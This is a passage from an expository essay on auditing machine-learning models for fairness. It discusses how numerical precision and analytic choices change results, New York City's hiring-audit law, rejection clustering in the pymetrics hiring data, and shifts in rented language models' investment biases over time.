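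FP8 also raised most people's scores, so the share of people the model selected rose from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu compared the settings with the same number of people selected in each, the FP8 model's selection gap was 5.4 points, which again fails the test. Its other gap was 4.8 points, which narrowly passes, but the change from 5.2 points was well within sampling error. The experiment therefore does not show that FP8 made the model fairer.

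Most changes between pass and fail happened where the sample was too small to show whether the model passed anyway. For the smaller language model and two of the simpler model types, 17 results had a 95% interval that contained the 5-point limit. The low-precision set-ups switched six of these between pass and fail, and none of the other 43.

Zhang and Chu found an exception in an exploratory analysis. The smaller language model had predicted at its original cut-off that almost nobody had a job, so they chose a more realistic one. At the new cut-off, FP8 reduced one gap from 7.4 to 4.6 points, which is below the 95% interval of 6.5 to 8.1 for the original gap. A clear result at one precision may therefore not hold at another, particularly when the change in precision alters many decisions, as it did here (about 13%).

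### When some choices are simply wrong

A multiverse analysis can exaggerate uncertainty if it includes choices that nobody could justify. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that such choices multiply quickly. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for every decision, only one combination (3%) is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide its result.

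"A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse" (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) distinguishes decisions whose options are practically equivalent, decisions with a better option, and decisions where nobody knows enough to tell. It argues that only equivalent options belong together in an ordinary multiverse analysis. When it is unclear whether the options are equivalent, it recommends treating the analysis as exploratory.

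This objection is strong when applied to the 28 evaluations of the insurance models. An evaluator who wants to know how a model treats the whole population has to use the full test set and keep every group, which rules out 26 of the 28. The remaining two differ only in whether they merge the minorities, and the right choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about each group or about minorities as a whole. Much of the range therefore comes from answering different questions. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups, but they included the practice because it occurs in published research and they wanted to show its effects.

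Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. Questionable choices belong in the analysis if its purpose is to show what analysts might plausibly have reported, but not if its purpose is to estimate one quantity. By this standard, Simson and colleagues provide good evidence that published fairness scores can depend on the evaluator, but much weaker evidence that a model's fairness is uncertain once the question is clear.

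Researchers can disagree about which choices are wrong. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed a large multiverse study in political science and, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), concluded that unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), who conducted the original study, answer that researchers disagree about what counts as justified, and that over 65% of the estimates in her restricted set were still not statistically significant. That figure alone does not show that the estimates conflict, because a less precise analysis can miss an effect that another detects.

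There is better evidence that competent analysts differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the data behind it. Other researchers assessed whether the methods were appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

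Fairness evaluations involve similar choices. In Zhang and Chu's census data, an unweighted gap describes the people in the test set, while a weighted gap describes the state's population. Weighting changed 4 of 96 conclusions about the reference models, more than TF32 changed. Both calculations are legitimate, so the evaluator has to say which population the result describes.

### Fixing the plan and reporting the range

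Evaluators can limit the problem by publishing their plan before they see any results, so that they cannot choose the groups, exclusions or tests based on the outcome. But as Del Giudice and Gangestad note, a plan fixed in advance may still be unrepresentative, and other reasonable plans might have produced different results. Evaluators can show how much their conclusions depend on the plan by reporting results for all the reasonable alternatives.

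Zhang and Chu's study shows the value of both planning tests in advance and reporting alternatives. In their planned tests, TF32 changed no conclusion about groups. They later tried nine other significance tests, and TF32 changed one conclusion in each of five. In one case, the model with TF32 flagged 10 instead of 11 of the 43 readmissions among Hispanic patients, and 199 instead of 200 of the 1,731 among white patients. This raised the adjusted p-value for the difference between the groups from 0.03 to 0.11, so the difference was no longer significant. A test designed for small samples found no significant difference with or without TF32. Because the main tests were planned, readers can tell that the researchers did not pick them for convenience, and the alternatives show that the model's decisions on one or two patients could change the answer.

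A model that passes 21 of 28 evaluations does not have a 75% chance of being fair, because the evaluations are not equally sound and many are minor variations on one another. Rohrer and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal to treat every result as a possibility, however rarely it occurs. This makes sense only if every analysis in the set is justified, and even then, they say, it is usually an unattractive way to read the results. An evaluator can also make the range of results look narrow or wide by choosing which analyses to include, so the advance plan should list the alternatives and give a reason for each.

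Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable numerical settings before scoring anyone. The auditor would then run the model at least twice under each setting and report the range of results separately from sampling error. This need not be expensive. At the rental price they used, running the smaller language model in strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about $42 per million decisions, so checking all 204,204 decisions would cost about $9.

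Evaluating a finished model in other ways takes little computing because it requires no retraining. Varying the design decisions takes more, but Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their 61,440 models was enough to identify the most important decisions.

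## What an audit of a deployed model certifies

New York City lets employers screen job applicants with software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias. The auditor examines the finished tool without retraining it. The audit figures describe how one system treated one set of applicants, and they stay accurate only while both remain much the same.

### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect on January 1, 2023, and the city began enforcing it on July 5. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), gives the detailed calculations.

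The auditor calculates the impact ratio used in disparate impact cases, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish the ratios and the number of applicants in each group. An employer can rely on an audit for one year. The city's web page on the law, NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still gave that limit in August 2026.

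In the department's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women pass the screening, compared with 215 of 412 white men. The women's impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths guideline. If one more of the 17 had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules do not require a margin of error. Under them, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

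If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer may use the scores differently. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half their members above the median, but 15% of one group and 5% of the other reach the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth selects the second group at a third of the first group's rate.

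NYC DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, while a first-time user can rely entirely on data from others. The law does not require an employer to change or abandon a tool with a low impact ratio, although other antidiscrimination laws still apply.

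In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how the city department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

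### One vendor and 156 employers

Combining data from many employers can hide large disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average it recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

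Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios are 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold.

The researchers also examined each position. They counted a disparity only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Black applicants faced such a disparity in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 47 of 883 positions and 14.7% of applications.

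Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs to explain the contrast. With invented numbers, suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job, and that the tool recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance. The combined rate is 55% for both groups, for an impact ratio of 1.00, but in finance alone the ratio for Black applicants is 0.60.

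Chance can explain only a few of the 82 flagged positions. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions, or roughly four. There may be somewhat more, because the test compares each group with the group that had the highest rate in that position, and the highest rate is often partly luck. But the same test flagged only 0.5% of positions for disparities against white applicants, compared with 10.6% for disparities against Black applicants.

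Analyzing each position separately gives less precise estimates. Each position received an average of about 90 applications from people who identified as Black. With 90 people and a selection rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points each way. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which makes the groups smaller. An auditor could publish the combined figures alongside those for each position, with margins of error for both.

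### Rejection by every model

An audit of group averages does not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Of those who applied for four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and of those who applied for ten, 4% were not. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, these shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline based on each position's rejection rate, and the observed share was above it for every number of applications.

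Sometimes the cause was a shared model, since 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. More often the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against a person in every application during that period.

The researchers also reanalysed 83,000 fictitious applications that economists had sent to 108 large US companies. In those data, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if companies decided independently. This is weaker evidence against shared algorithms than it seems, because the economists had made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Companies that decide independently could still repeatedly reject someone poorly suited to most jobs. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants'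 quality.

To see whether applying more widely would help, they asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 existing models. They obtained results for 939, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11%. Nobody applies for every job, so they also simulated applications to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. A person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of receiving no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

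These results are relevant to the philosophical argument, mentioned in connection with recidivism, that arbitrary rejection becomes a serious problem when many employers share one rule. The study and that argument have an author in common. If a single employer rejects people because of a meaningless pattern in its data, they can apply elsewhere. If many employers use the same rule, those people lose a large share of their opportunities, and that harm needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none because it does not help employers find better workers, and even that benefit might not be enough to justify the harm.

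The hiring data support the factual premise that rejections cluster on the same people. They do not show that the rejections were arbitrary, because some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. If the rule is arbitrary, the philosophical argument is a reason to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, so that one flawed pattern does not exclude the same person everywhere. Giving each employer a model trained with a different seed would achieve this only if the models made different decisions about that person.

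The study cannot show how much retrained models would disagree, because the researchers did not retrain any. Their simulation only rescored people with models that pymetrics had already built, and they could not see how pymetrics developed those models. The disparities in the 82 positions are therefore specific to those models and their applicants. Training with another random seed, or with another 50 employees as examples, might have produced a model that had smaller disparities or rejected different people.

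### The same pitch, thirteen months apart

The pymetrics models always give the same score for the same game results. Many companies now rent language models instead, and the provider can change these at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of such a model still describes it a year later. The models read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much.

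The profiles varied the founder's gender, origin and university. The founder's name indicated one of six origins, such as white American, French or Kurdish. The university was either a prestigious one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. This gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times for each pitch. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again in October 2026, when the audit also added five pitches. In total, the audit made 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

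On the original pitch, founders from prestigious universities received more money in all 16 runs. Facchini uses this as an example of a large, widespread preference whose size can be tracked over time, but does not call it unfair, since education is not a protected trait and investors might have an economic reason to value it.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. The next table shows several of its preferences as Cohen's d, the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the model invested more, on average, in the first kind of founder listed in that row.

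| Comparison, GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious or less prestigious university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female or male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of a prestigious university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. Nine such effects, tested jointly, differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant once Facchini allowed for differences between names and for multiple tests. Asking about the same name many times gives a precise result for that name but little information about other names, and each origin had only three names per gender.

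Moving to a successor model also changed the size of the university advantage.

| Provider | Advantage in euros, original | Advantage in euros, successor | Cohen's d, original | Cohen's d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The original Google and Mistral models had been retired by the time their successors were tested. The OpenAI figures come from the same day, while the other comparisons span a year. The advantage in euros and the standardised advantage can move in opposite directions. Mistral's successor model gave a smaller advantage in euros, but its investments varied much less overall, so the standardised advantage more than doubled.

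The pattern of preferences differed significantly between the original model and its successor for all four providers. For the university advantage alone, only the increase at DeepSeek remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. The gap in how often DeepSeek's model funded the two kinds of founder rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in the amount among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who compared only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

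The October repeats make the changes over a year harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, went from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, a larger shift than GPT-4.1's in a year. OpenAI's newer model fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in the same five weeks, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, too little to estimate how much its results normally vary between runs. The audit gives good evidence that results can go out of date, but weak evidence of how fast they usually do.

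### Changes by a provider and changes of seed

A provider's change to a model can look much like retraining with a new seed to the company using it. The model's name and general quality may stay the same while its treatment of some group shifts, and an audit done before the change does not reveal the shift.

A new seed changes only the random elements of training, whereas a provider may change the training data, the design or the safety filters, and may do so to alter how the model treats some group. Such a change can shift results consistently in one direction, and the spread between seeds does not limit its size. A provider can also change a model's answers without retraining it, for example by altering the numerical precision, as in Zhang and Chu's experiments. Facchini could not tell which kind of change had affected GPT-4.1, or whether OpenAI had replaced the model behind the name.

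Providers' documents confirm that both kinds of change occur. OpenAI states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can affect the output of the same model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to a newer one, while the old name continued to work. Providers state notice periods of zero to six months for retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the audit. No contract Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay stable.

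New York's one-year limit is therefore longer than any of these notice periods. The city's rule also does not define when an updated model counts as a new tool.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the supplier must assess whether the system complies with the Act and then monitor it throughout its lifetime. Software for choosing start-up investments is not on the high-risk list. If a hiring system uses a rented language model, the hiring system's supplier must do the monitoring, but the model's provider controls changes to the model. Facchini finds no notice period for such changes in the Act. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

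### What audits could add

Repeated training would show whether a disparity is typical of a vendor's procedure. Someone who rents a large language model cannot do this, but a vendor like pymetrics trains small models on game results and could retrain them with little computing. It could vary the seed, the employees it uses as examples and the random profiles it compares them with. If ten versions for one position all had impact ratios near 0.7, the vendor would need to change its data or method. If the ratios ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, it might already have a better model, though it would have to confirm that on new applicants.

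An audit's conclusions should also be checked by rerunning it with different seeds. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* reruns entire audits, each of which recommends one of five ways to train or adjust a model. Two audits with different seeds recommended different methods 53.8% of the time, compared with 80% for random picks. The seed also changed which records the audit sampled, so training was only part of the cause. Hiding demographic labels from the training methods changed the recommendation less often, in 37.3% of comparisons. Without the figure for ordinary reruns, a reader could easily have attributed most of those changes to the missing labels.

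Someone also has to decide which people an audit should test the system on. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, would give that choice to several groups with an interest in the system, including activists, journalists and the people it affects. They want every claim of fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" Each group assembles its own stress test, and the system passes if it reaches a performance level set in advance.

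For example, an organisation of disabled people could collect game results from players with limited hand movement who do well in their jobs. Such people might be too rare in an employer's records to affect any published ratio. The organisation could keep the examples private so that the vendor could not train on them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that keeping examples private makes errors harder to fix, because developers learn more when they can see individual mistakes. Hand-picked examples also can't show how common a failure is among all applicants, so these tests would only supplement impact ratios.

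Lopez-Paz and colleagues would also have providers digitally sign their predictions, creating a record they could not later deny. Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that auditors keep their exact prompts and scoring rules. Version labels are not enough on their own, since the label on Claude's responses stayed the same while its results changed. A company could check for such changes by regularly giving the model the same test cases.

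These repeat tests have to be large. With 5,400 calls in each run, Facchini's design had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the university or gender effect for the names tested. Detecting a change half that size would take about four times as many calls. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirects a model, instead of only at fixed intervals. Catching unannounced changes would still require regular checks. Running the test several times before any change would show how much the results normally vary.

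Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models. A preference that appears in every model from several providers will probably appear in the next one too. A company could use such an audit to learn what to look for, but the audit couldn't certify that a particular model meets a numerical limit, because the size of the preference varied too much between models.

### When auditing the deployed model is enough

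An employer can object that only the deployed model affects applicants, so fairer versions that other random seeds might have produced do not help them. On this view, the auditor should test the deployed model thoroughly and ignore the alternatives.

Auditing the deployed model is the right approach when the question is how that fixed model treats the people it screens. The employer has to keep an exact copy of the model and record the settings. The test data have to resemble the actual applicants and include enough people for each position. The pymetrics study shows how much such an audit can establish. It found disparities for Black applicants in 82 positions, and retraining would not change that finding.

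Testing one model is not enough to judge a vendor's method. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. This finding did not guarantee the same result for the company's hundreds of other models or for later applicants. A regulator checking whether the method reliably limits disparities would have to sample many deployed models and compare retrained versions of some of them. Retrained versions could also show whether the vendor had a less discriminatory alternative, which testing the deployed model alone cannot show.

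An employer that rents a language model usually can't keep an exact copy of it. Additional training runs wouldn't solve this, because the provider's next change may be something other than a new seed. The employer can repeat the audit when the model changes, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. If it runs the model itself, it decides when the model changes, and an audit of that version can remain useful until the employer updates the model or the applicants change.
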